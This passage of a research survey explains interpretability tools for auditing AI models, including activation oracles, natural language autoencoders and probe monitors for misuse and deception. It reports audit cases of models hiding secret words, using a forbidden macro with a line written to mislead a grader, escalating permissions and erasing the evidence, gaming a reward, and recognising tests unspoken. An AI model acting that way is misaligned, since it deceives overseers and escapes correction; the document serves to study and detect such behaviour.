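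Kimi K2.5 has 37 times as many parameters as Gemma but used only 18 times as many GPU-minutes, about 71 in total. One reason is that Kimi is a mixture of experts, a model whose feed-forward layers are split into many blocks, only a few of which process each token. GLM-5 took longer than Kimi even though it is smaller and had more GPUs, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to GPU time. NNsight has no times in this test because it ran out of memory on several machines, even with small models.

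At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, the Kimi run would cost about $3.50, or one cent per sample. Keeping the 16 GPUs available for a month would cost about $35,000. Renting is therefore cheap for an audit that takes a few hours, but a team that wants access to a large model at any time would do better to share the hardware, as NDIF's users do.

The main drawback of vLLM-Lens is that it reads and changes only the residual stream. This is enough for most probes and for steering, but not for a transcoder, which takes its input from inside a layer. NNsight can access the input and output of every component, but vLLM-Lens's developers found its intervention graphs hard to debug. *vLLM Hook* (Ko and Chen, 2026) presents another open plug-in that can save or change a model's internal values during a run.

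### Thirty-four places to read

Neuronpedia, the public site for feature dictionaries, released its own software, interp-engine, on 31 August 2026. It also uses vLLM by default but can read and change activations at 34 points in the model (Lin, 2026, *Introducing: interp-engine*). The points have the same names in every supported model, from GPT-2 to Gemma 4, so researchers comparing two models don't have to work out which internal values correspond. Neuronpedia uses it for its own tools, including steering and circuit tracing.

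Lin claims that interp-engine has more than 40 times the throughput of Transformers on large models such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In a demonstration that ran Jacobian Lens, one of Neuronpedia's interpretability tools, on the same model, interp-engine finished about seven times as fast as Transformers and gave the same output. Both comparisons are with Transformers, which is slow, so we can't tell from them whether interp-engine is faster than vLLM-Lens or the new NNsight. Here too, much of the gain probably comes from vLLM.

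For an audit, the accuracy checks may matter more than the speed, because a wrong activation can look normal, as the example with two GPUs showed, and a probe will still give it a score. Lin compared the software's results with those of Transformers and other interpretability tools on more than 50 models. He found wrong outputs in some of the other tools and helped correct them. Anyone can rerun the comparisons with the published scripts.

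### Three billion activations from Kimi K2 Thinking

Goodfire needed activations in bulk to train a sparse autoencoder on Kimi K2 Thinking, another trillion-parameter model from Moonshot AI. It fed the model 3 billion tokens of prepared text and saved the activations from one layer. Because the text already existed, Goodfire needed only the prefill phase. It left out support for CUDA graphs. These recorded sequences of GPU operations mostly speed up decoding, and they make it harder to save activations selectively.

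Writing activations to disk must not hold up the forward pass, so Goodfire split the work into steps that run in parallel. The GPU first makes a quick copy within its own memory and adds a short note about the copy to a queue. A separate process moves the copy to the computer's main memory. Another process sorts the rows by request and token, compresses them and writes them to disk.

With this arrangement, one machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second. At that rate, three billion tokens would take 214,000 seconds, or about 60 hours. Ten machines would need six hours, which matches Goodfire's figure. Either way, the job takes 476 GPU-hours, or about $1,400 at the price assumed above.

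The compressed activations came to about 33 terabytes. If each activation has 7,168 two-byte numbers, the width I expect for this family of models, the uncompressed total is 3 billion × 7,168 × 2 bytes = 43 terabytes. Compression therefore reduced the size by about a quarter. Storing 60 layers instead of one would take about 2.6 petabytes before compression.

At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, storing the 33 terabytes would cost $660 a month, and the total would exceed the cost of the GPUs after a little more than two months. An auditor who keeps only a probe's score for each token would need just 6 gigabytes for 3 billion scores, at two bytes per score.

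Goodfire reports that the autoencoder found interpretable features and that turning them up or down as the model wrote its chain of thought changed the text. Goodfire shows a few examples but gives no measurements of how well the autoencoder reconstructs the activations or how reliably the steering works.

### Which parts outsiders can use

| System | Who supplies the GPUs | Where it reads | Large model it has run | Code |
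|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNsight with NDIF | NDIF or the user | any component | Llama-3.1-405B | open, including the server |
| vLLM-Lens | the user | residual stream | Kimi K2.5 | open |
| interp-engine | the user | 34 points | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | open |
| Goodfire's modified SGLang | Goodfire | residual stream | Kimi K2 Thinking | described only |

Open code lets outsiders inspect a tool as well as use it. For vLLM-Lens, they can trace the installable package to its source because UKGovernmentBEIS's *vLLM plugin for interacting with activations during inference* links version 1.1.0 to a specific snapshot of the government's public repository.

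Goodfire's post describes the design in enough detail that a skilled team could rebuild it, since SGLang and the weights of Kimi K2 Thinking are public. But the post doesn't announce a release of the modified server, the activations or the trained dictionary. Another team would have to pay to collect its own activations and train its own dictionary. That dictionary might contain different features, which would still leave the team unable to check the ones Goodfire found.

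## Natural language autoencoders: translating activations into text

Software such as vLLM-Lens can save activations from a trillion-parameter model, but someone still has to work out what the numbers mean. Feature dictionaries and attribution graphs produce lists and diagrams that people must then interpret. Other tools use a language model trained to take an activation as input and write about it in ordinary English. Some of these answer an auditor's questions, while natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describe an activation without needing a question.

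### Models that answer questions about activations

The question-answering tools build on LatentQA, a 2024 method by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt. Barez and colleagues describe each training example as an activation, a question and an answer. The activation comes from a "control prompt" designed to give the model a known property, so the researchers know the right answer. In one example, a user tells the model to construct a logical paradox about quantum mechanics in its next response, then asks whether it has any thought-provoking ideas to discuss. The question is how the assistant engages the user, and the answer is that it presents paradoxes involving quantum mechanics.

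In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models on a wider mix of tasks to answer almost any question about an activation. They kept the LatentQA data and added seven classification datasets, rewritten as yes/no questions such as whether a film review is positive. They also added a task that needs no labels, in which the model receives activations from up to 20 neighbouring tokens and has to write the tokens that came just before or after them. The full mix had about a million examples.

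The oracle is a copy of the model under study with a small set of added weights. Its prompt contains one placeholder for each activation, as in "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the software changes the residual stream at each placeholder:

new vector = old vector + length of old vector × (activation / length of activation)

If the old vector is (3, 4), its length is 5. An activation of (0, 20) has the direction (0, 1), so the new vector is (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). Only the activation's direction affects the result, so the oracle can accept inputs of very different sizes. Karvonen and colleagues gave it the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's. From this, an auditing agent could tell, for example, that the fine-tuning data had contained risky financial advice.

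The main tests used models that withheld information. The Taboo test used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier white-box method. When a version of Llama 3.3 70B was following coded instructions that it would not reveal, the scores were closer, at 59 percent for the oracle and 52 percent for the best earlier white-box method.

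### When an oracle rebuilds the text

An activation contains a lot of information about the text before it, so an oracle can reconstruct that text and then answer the question as any reader would. Researchers call this text inversion. The answers can be correct, but an auditor who already has the transcript learns nothing from them.

To test whether oracles can read information that isn't in the text, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people. They then gave each model only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle for the person's favourite food. The oracle couldn't answer by rebuilding the text, because the food isn't in it. The oracles for open-weight models answered about 14 percent of such questions correctly, compared with 5 percent for models without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent. When asked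 directly, the fine-tuned models answered over 80 percent correctly. So oracles can read some information that isn't in the text, but they missed most of it in this test.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) blame part of the problem on the LatentQA data. Many of its questions are about details of a prompt that the activations may not contain, which could teach an oracle to guess or answer vaguely. To make replacement data, they have a language model split a chain of thought in two and write a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the first part's text but plausibly answerable from its activations.

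The new questions raised the oracle's score on AObench, a benchmark the team built, from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. Reading five neighbouring layers, training on text the model itself had written, and inserting activations more strongly brought the score to 0.435. Bauer and colleagues call the capability gains marginal and say the oracle still hallucinates frequently, though its answers are more specific.

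They also found that some earlier tests had underestimated oracles. On a yes/no test for sycophancy, the original oracle was right half the time, no better than chance, and tended to answer "No" to everything. But the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" still separated sycophantic from non-sycophantic cases with an AUROC of 0.83.

Asking the same question several times also helps. On the Taboo test, Bauer and colleagues took ten answers per case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6 to 94.3 percent, but the filter discarded about four-fifths of the cases. An auditor may prefer to keep every answer and use agreement to decide which to investigate first.

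### A blind spot for the secret word

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that oracles worked worst when trained on the activations of the suspect model itself. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, then trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations. In the setting with the clearest effect, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word in 94 percent of cases. Oracles trained on a copy with a different secret did so in 71 percent, and those trained on a copy with the same secret in only 35 percent.

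The information still reached these oracles. A probe could identify the secret word from their internal activations, and switching off their fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23 made the correct answer more likely again. Oracles may learn to ignore a concept that is present in every training example because it never helps them choose between answers.

Bersia and Gaintseva tested only one base model and five words, and the differences were small when the suspect models had learned to refuse questions about their secret. Still, the result suggests training the oracle on an earlier version of the suspect model if one is available. If a behaviour emerged during the original training, there may be no earlier version without it.

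### Putting readable concepts before the answer

An oracle's answer doesn't show what it is based on. Transluce's *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi et al., 2025) addresses this by first reducing the activation to a short list of concepts. An encoder scores each activation against 32,768 concept directions and keeps the 16 highest scores. A decoder, a modified copy of the model under study, receives only the resulting concepts and the question. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so its concepts have to be useful for many different questions.

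The first stage of training needs no labelled answers. Huang and colleagues cut web text into three segments of 16 tokens and gave the model the first two. The encoder compressed the activations from the middle segment, and the decoder used the result to predict the third. They then trained the decoder on questions about the model's assumptions about its user, such as their job or marital status. With enough text in the first stage, the decoder matched a LatentQA decoder on gender and age, which were not in the second-stage training data, even though LatentQA uses the whole activation.

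Some of the decoder's answers can be checked against the encoder's list of active concepts. When Llama-3.1-8B refused a harmful request, its response typically cited the user's safety, but the decoder's answer cited legal liability. The encoder's list included concepts described as relating to liability.

The concepts aren't always so clear. For a question about a male user, Huang and colleagues list the names "Jeff" and "Luis" as the relevant concepts. The labels come from the same automated pipeline that Transluce used for neurons, so they can be wrong in the same ways. The concepts' interpretability scores also stop improving after around 100 million tokens of training.

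### The verbaliser and the reconstructor

With all of these tools, the auditor has to think of the right question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., Anthropic, 2026) describes a method that needs neither a question nor a set of known answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both made from copies of the target model. The verbaliser takes one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it. The reconstructor, a copy cut off after the layer that the activation came from, predicts the original activation from the description alone.

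loss = average squared distance between each activation and its reconstruction

The idea is that a description must contain much of what is in the activation if the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to length one and report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − loss / (average squared distance between each activation and the mean activation)

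Suppose there are only two activations, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). Their mean is (0.6, 0), and the squared distance from each activation to the mean is 0.64. If the reconstructor returns (0.6, 0.4) and (0.6, −0.4), each squared error is 0.16, so the FVE is 1 − 0.16/0.64 = 0.75. An FVE of 1 means the reconstructions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always guessing the mean.

The first number, 0.6, is the same in both activations, so the reconstructor can memorise it and the description can leave it out. This suggests that an NLA trained only on a suspect model's activations could, like Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles, omit something that is always present. This doesn't always happen, since an NLA did reveal something about a model's hidden motive in Anthropic's auditing game.

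Training starts with a supervised stage, the warm start, because an untrained copy of the model writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut texts at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" at each point. The verbaliser learned to write these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Opus was given only the text, so at this stage the verbaliser learned to write another model's guesses. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

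The next stage is reinforcement learning. In the version for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from each one. If three descriptions give squared errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, the average is 0.4, so training makes the first two more likely and the third less likely. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations more accurately from the descriptions. The final FVE was between 0.6 and 0.8.

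### Checking for a hidden code

This loss does not require readable English. The verbaliser and reconstructor could develop a private code in which, say, a semicolon means that the text is about law. In some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. To prevent this, training also penalises the verbaliser for moving too far from the word probabilities it had after the warm start. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes this penalty as a trade-off between the training signal and the initial writing style.

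Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions hid information in a code by changing their wording but not their meaning. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the fraction of variance explained (FVE) only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Summarising them in two or three sentences lowered it much more, but a summary also leaves out real information.

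The tests are good evidence against a code hidden in the wording, but weaker evidence against one hidden in the choice of claims, since a paraphrase repeats the same claims. In a related experiment, deleting a false claim worsened the reconstruction more when the claim was related to the text, though the trend was noisy. So a false detail may help the reconstructor while misleading a human reader.

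A good reconstruction also doesn't prove that a description is useful. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a very similar method that Chalnev developed independently. The method's descriptions were specific enough to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, but simple probes classified the same activations better. Chalnev concluded that the high score mostly showed the two models were working together, not that the descriptions were good.

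### The Russian reply

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early training versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the prompt mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model took the user to be a Russian speaker writing in English, and they referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

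They then counted references to languages in the descriptions for five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. References to the language of the eventual reply appeared long before the reply, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. This made it unlikely that the NLA was mentioning foreign languages at random.

The model seemed to focus so heavily on the user's supposed native language that the researchers suspected some training prompts had been translated into English while their answers were left in the original language. They searched for such examples and found them. Retraining the model without them would be the most direct test of whether they caused the behaviour, but finding data that matched such a specific prediction already strongly supports that explanation.

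Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that they would have made this finding with an oracle, because nobody would have known what to ask. Even if they had asked whether the model represented the user as Russian, the oracle's answer might have been yes just because the question was leading.

### The rigged calculator

In another part of the audit, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. It might have been deliberately hiding it, or simply reporting an answer it already had instead of the tool's.

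The NLA descriptions supported the second explanation, suggesting that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and later returned to that answer. References to deception and to an incorrect answer appeared only at the token where the model reported its answer. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

Attribution graphs confirmed the early calculation. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the problem, before it called the tool. When it wrote the answer, it attended to both numbers, but more strongly to the one it had calculated. The conclusion about intent rests on where the references to deception appeared, and an NLA can miss things.

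### Thoughts about a grader

During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, testers examined a training task that prohibited macros. The model used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. It never mentioned a grader in its writing, but the NLA descriptions did, and they described the line as a way to mislead the grader. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) mentions another case, in which an early version of the model devised an exploit to gain extra permissions and then removed the evidence. The NLA described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection.

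Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied this kind of reasoning in a simpler setting with Opus 4.6. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the NLA descriptions did.

To test whether this information affected the answer, they edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activations at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. The edit never mentioned odd numbers as an answer, so it seems to have changed what the model represented about the reward.

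However, the setting is fragile. Small changes to the prompt affected how often the model gave even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public API. A similar edit in a poem, from a rabbit to a mouse, changed the rhyme only about half the time.

### Measuring unverbalised evaluation awareness

The same audit tried to measure how often Opus 4.6 recognised a test without saying so. For each transcript, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from the model's responses and had the NLA describe the activation at each. An AI grader then checked the descriptions for signs that the model thought it was being tested, and the transcript was flagged if at least one description showed them. Two of the researchers checked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97 percent.

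A transcript counts as flagged if the grader flags any of its 50 descriptions, so even rare mistakes can produce many false alarms. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 100, independently each time, it would flag 39 percent of ordinary transcripts. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's summary of the research, reports that fewer than 1 percent of transcripts were flagged among real conversations from users who had allowed training on their data. If errors are independent, that would mean the grader wrongly flags fewer than one description in 5,000, so false alarms don't seem to be a big problem on ordinary text.

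No one can observe what the model really believed, so the researchers made three changes that should have affected it:

- They compared tests with real use. The NLA measure was above 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. It reached 16 percent on a test of destructive actions in coding and 26 percent on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. It also flagged two of 50 internal coding transcripts, but both were about designing evaluations.
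- They steered the model towards or away from awareness of being tested. On all six evaluations they tried, the measure moved in the expected direction.
- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise.

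The results agree, but each also has a simpler explanation. Steering adds a direction that represents being tested, so an NLA should be able to read it back whether or not the model was already thinking about being tested. Making a prompt more realistic also changes its style, and the NLA may be describing the style. The grader counted "Consistent with swebench task format" as a sign of awareness of being tested, but a model could recognise the format without expecting anyone to judge its behaviour.

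In the blackmail simulation, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Here, by contrast, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned being tested, so it missed cases that anyone reading the transcript would have found.

Random sampling explains part of this. If a 5,000-token response contains 50 tokens about being tested, a random sample of 50 tokens has about a 60 percent chance of missing all of them. More worryingly, the NLA descriptions for tokens right next to these remarks didn't indicate awareness of being tested either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only to compare conditions, not to estimate what share of the tests the model recognised.

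### The Jacobian Lens

The Jacobian Lens, introduced by Gurnee and colleagues in 2026, is a less compute-intensive way to read what a model could say. It estimates how an activation would affect the model's next words. The activation normally passes through the remaining layers, but the lens replaces those layers with one matrix. The matrix records how much each number in the final vector changes, on average, when a number in the activation changes slightly.

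word scores = output matrix · average Jacobian · activation

Suppose raising the first number of an activation by 1 raises the score for "test" by 0.3 on average, and raising the second by 1 lowers it by 0.1. The activation (5, 2) then gives "test" a score of 5 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 = 1.3. The lens needs only matrix multiplications, but it scores single words and doesn't show how they fit together.

Donnelly and colleagues tested the lens on their model organism, which prints the sign § when it recognises a test. They added up the probabilities that the lens gave to words about testing and compared them with those for words about real use. The table shows AUROC scores for the best probe, lens setting and oracle setting, all read just before the model began its reasoning:

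| Prompts | Probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (user conversations) | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| EvalAwareBench (evaluation-awareness test) | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers (evaluation-awareness test) | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |

These uneven scores somewhat overstate how well the methods work, because the researchers picked the best of many versions of each. I left out a fourth set, BBH, because its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973.

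Donnelly and colleagues did not test NLAs. Testing them would be useful even though the sign mostly tracks exam questions, because it gives a separate label for every prompt, which Anthropic's study lacked.

### False details and the choice of layer

NLA descriptions often include false details. For example, an NLA described a text about Korean historical records as mentioning the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a source that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and that claims repeated over several tokens were more likely to be true. An auditor can check claims about the text against the text itself, but has no similar way to check claims about the model's thoughts.

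Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims made by an NLA for Qwen3-8B by adding a short final training stage in which an AI judge rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. The judge can only verify claims about the text, so it is unclear whether claims about the model's thoughts also became more accurate.

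An NLA can also miss information by reading the wrong layer. In the auditing game, auditors without access to the model's training data found its hidden motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts using an NLA that read a layer just before the middle. NLAs that read a layer two-thirds of the way through described some of the model's odd habits but never the motive that connected them. Bazzani and Mossing gave their NLA activations from 28 layers at once. It became better at finding secret words that the original NLA had read more easily from early layers, and did about as well or better on their other tests.

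Longer training doesn't always help either. Some of Bazzani and Mossing's scores peaked early and then fell while reconstruction kept improving. One of these scores measured whether the NLA mentioned a method the model could have used to solve a maths problem. The NLA may gradually replace details that help an auditor with ones that help rebuild the activation.

They also tested whether an NLA could reveal facts that the model recognised but did not report, such as a writer's native language. Qwen3-8B identified these facts more accurately from the NLA's descriptions than from the original text, but Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate still using the text alone. An auditor may therefore learn more about a small target model by having a stronger model read the transcript, but a stronger model is rarely available when the target is itself one of the strongest.

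### Cost, and which NLAs are public

For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on two machines with eight H100 chips each. This comes to 16 × 36 = 576 GPU-hours, or about $1,700 at the earlier assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, excluding the warm start. Training an activation oracle for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B took only 90 hours on H200 chips.

Running an NLA takes more compute than training one if the auditor has many transcripts. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 1,000-token transcript takes 500,000 tokens of output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Even if it described only 50 activations per conversation, a service with a million conversations a day would have to generate 25 billion tokens daily.

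An auditor can generate fewer descriptions by first averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens. With windows of 16 tokens, the 1,000-token transcript needs 63 descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing found that averaging made invented facts easier to detect, as long as the window was no longer than the invented passage. But it made the Taboo word harder to find, because the information about it was concentrated in a few tokens. So averaging works best for an auditor who already knows roughly how many tokens the signal spans.

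Anthropic has released its NLA training code and NLAs for several open-weight models. In May 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) listed two that anyone could use through Neuronpedia's website or API, one for layer 41 of Gemma 3 27B and one for layer 53 of Llama 3.3 70B. Both layers are about two-thirds of the way through the model, the same depth at which Anthropic's NLAs missed the hidden motive. The default limit is 120 requests an hour, each for up to 16 tokens, so a 1,000-token transcript uses about half an hour's allowance.

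These NLAs may also work on modified versions of the two models. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an NLA trained on one model explains nearly as much of the activation variance in lightly fine-tuned versions of that model as in the original. NLAs for closed models are harder to release. Anthropic's NLAs for Claude consist of modified copies of Claude, so publishing them would give away much of the model.

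## Activation probes as monitors of live traffic

A natural language autoencoder generates about 500 tokens for each activation, too many to check every conversation on a busy service. A probe turns the same activation into a single number. Google DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini to detect people seeking help with cyberattacks, and Anthropic uses one to filter traffic before a larger classifier checks for dangerous requests about weapons. Both systems are meant to detect misuse by users. Other researchers are trying to build probes that detect when a model is lying, but have found it hard to tell whether those probes work.

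### How a probe scores a conversation

A linear probe measures an activation along a direction, as described earlier, but training sets the numbers in that direction, called weights. The probe then adds a constant and passes the total through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

score = sigmoid(weights · activation + constant), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

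If a probe has weights (1.5, −1, 0.5) and a constant of −2, a made-up activation of (2, 1, 3) gives a total of 3 − 1 + 1.5 − 2 = 1.5, which the sigmoid converts to about 0.82.

A developer trains the probe by running labelled texts through the model, saving the activations, and adjusting the probe's weights, but not the model's, to reduce a loss. The loss is −ln(score) for a harmful text and −ln(1 − score) for a harmless one. A score of 0.82 therefore gives a loss of about 0.2 if the text is harmful and about 1.7 if it is harmless, so confident mistakes affect the probe's weights most.

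The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations to write its answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) count 377,000 operations per token for a probe that reads all layers of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

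A conversation can have thousands of tokens, so the developer also has to combine many totals into one. Averaging them is the obvious method, but it can miss a short harmful request in a long prompt. Suppose each of the 50 tokens in a harmful request gets a total of 4, every other token gets −1, and the probe raises an alarm when the average is above zero. The probe catches the request in a 100-token prompt, where the average is (200 − 50) / 100 = 1.5, but misses it in a 10,000-token prompt, where the average is (200 − 9,950) / 10,000 = −0.975.

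Taking the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens gives 4 in both cases. But a long prompt contains more ten-token windows, each of which could cause a false alarm. If one harmless window in 10 million crossed the threshold, independently of the others, the probe would wrongly flag about 10 percent of prompts with a million tokens.

### Google DeepMind's trouble with long prompts

Google DeepMind ran into both problems, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes on activations from the middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using only 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short. Adding long prompts made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations no longer fitted in the chips' memory. They tested the probes on prompts that included whole code repositories. The harmless prompts of this kind averaged over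 900,000 tokens.

| Classifier, in Kramár and colleagues | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| Attention probe over ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
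| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% |

An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily in its average, but this helped little when a few relevant tokens were buried among hundreds of thousands of others. The version that Kramár and colleagues selected computes the weighted average within each ten-token window and keeps the highest result. Although trained only on short prompts, it did nearly as well on long ones as the probe trained on long prompts, which required more compute.

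The false-alarm figures for long prompts are rough because the test had only 812 harmless prompts, and 1.2 percent of those is about ten. The selected probe was still weak on conversations with several turns, perhaps because the training data included only 41 such conversations.

Overall, the selected probe performed nearly as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues set its threshold by weighting a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The probe still flagged 0.7 percent of ordinary coding prompts, which would mean 70,000 false alarms a day on a service that receives 10 million such prompts daily.

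### Rare harm and a second check

When harm is rare, false alarms outnumber real ones, as in the earlier example of a million conversations. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 of 10 million exchanges are harmful. A probe that catches 95 percent of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest raises 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

A second check can then examine only the flagged exchanges. If it keeps 95 percent of the true alarms and 1 percent of the false ones, about 90 true and 100 false alarms remain, and a small team could read them all. The second check can use a lot of compute per exchange, since it handles only about one exchange in 1,000. But it cannot catch harmful exchanges that the probe missed, and it misses about five more.

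The 1 percent figure also assumes that the second check can tell apart cases that the probe could not. If questions about chemistry homework set off both, many more false alarms will remain. Cunningham and colleagues have some evidence on this from comparing the scores that different classifiers gave to recorded attempts to get weapons information out of a model. The probe's scores agreed less with those of a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 than the scores of two fine-tuned language models agreed with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with the Haiku classifier's also worked better than using either alone.

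In Anthropic's production system, the probe reads all layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and scores every exchange while the model is writing. If the score crosses a threshold, the Haiku classifier reads the exchange too, and the final decision uses 0.55 times the probe's total plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Kramár and colleagues instead let their probe decide the cases it scores very high or very low, and send only the uncertain ones to a language model. Sending about 8 percent of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars are wide.

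Anthropic ran its system on real Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of exchanges for further checking, and the full system flagged 0.05 percent of all exchanges for refusal. That is fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges the probe sent on, close to the 1 percent in the invented example. Anthropic's probe could use a much looser threshold than the one in that example because its flags alone don't block anything. The system cost about a fortieth as much to run as an earlier one that applied a single large classifier to every exchange.

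The 0.05 percent includes both correct refusals and mistakes, and Cunningham and colleagues don't say how many were mistakes. If nearly all were mistakes, a service with 10 million exchanges would wrongly refuse about 5,000. Some users regularly find these refusals a nuisance. Anthropic warns on a help page that its safety classifiers may interrupt legitimate security work such as malware analysis, and it lets qualifying professionals apply for reduced blocking. People who tried to get past the two companies' monitors also sometimes succeeded.

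Training a probe to judge an answer while the model is still writing it is also difficult because the labels apply to whole exchanges, and a harmful exchange can begin with the same words as a harmless one. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 on that shared beginning, although nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues first smooth the totals over 16 tokens, then weight each token's loss by e raised to its smoothed total. A token with a smoothed total of −3 counts about 148 times less than one with a total of 2, so scoring the beginning as harmless adds almost nothing to the loss. Both changes improved the probe, and combining them worked best.

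### Deception probes since 2025

Probes for deception are less developed. In the best-known early study, published in 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research worked with Llama 3.3 70B. They told the model in a system prompt to be either honest or deceptive, had it complete simple factual statements, and trained a linear probe to separate the two sets of activations. According to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), they then tested the probe in scenarios where the model deceived someone without being told to, such as one about insider trading.

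The study reported that the probe caught at least 96 percent of deceptive answers with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Cooney, Africa and Irving (*Did you lie?*, 2026) repeated the study at UK AISI and found a discrepancy in the published code that sets the probe's threshold. With the discrepancy corrected, the probe caught 73.2 percent of deceptive answers.

Later work also raised doubts about using a single direction. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found between 20 and nearly 100 separate directions related to deception, depending on the model. The best probes were over 90 percent accurate at recognising deceptive arguments, but probes on models with 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance.

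A probe with a good average score can also perform poorly at the low false-alarm rates that monitoring needs. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification by AI agents. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979, where 1 is perfect, but it caught only 56.8 percent of cases at a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, and 18.9 percent at a rate of 1 percent. On the invented service with 10 million exchanges, the 1 percent setting would produce about 100,000 false alarms and find about 19 of the 100 harmful exchanges.

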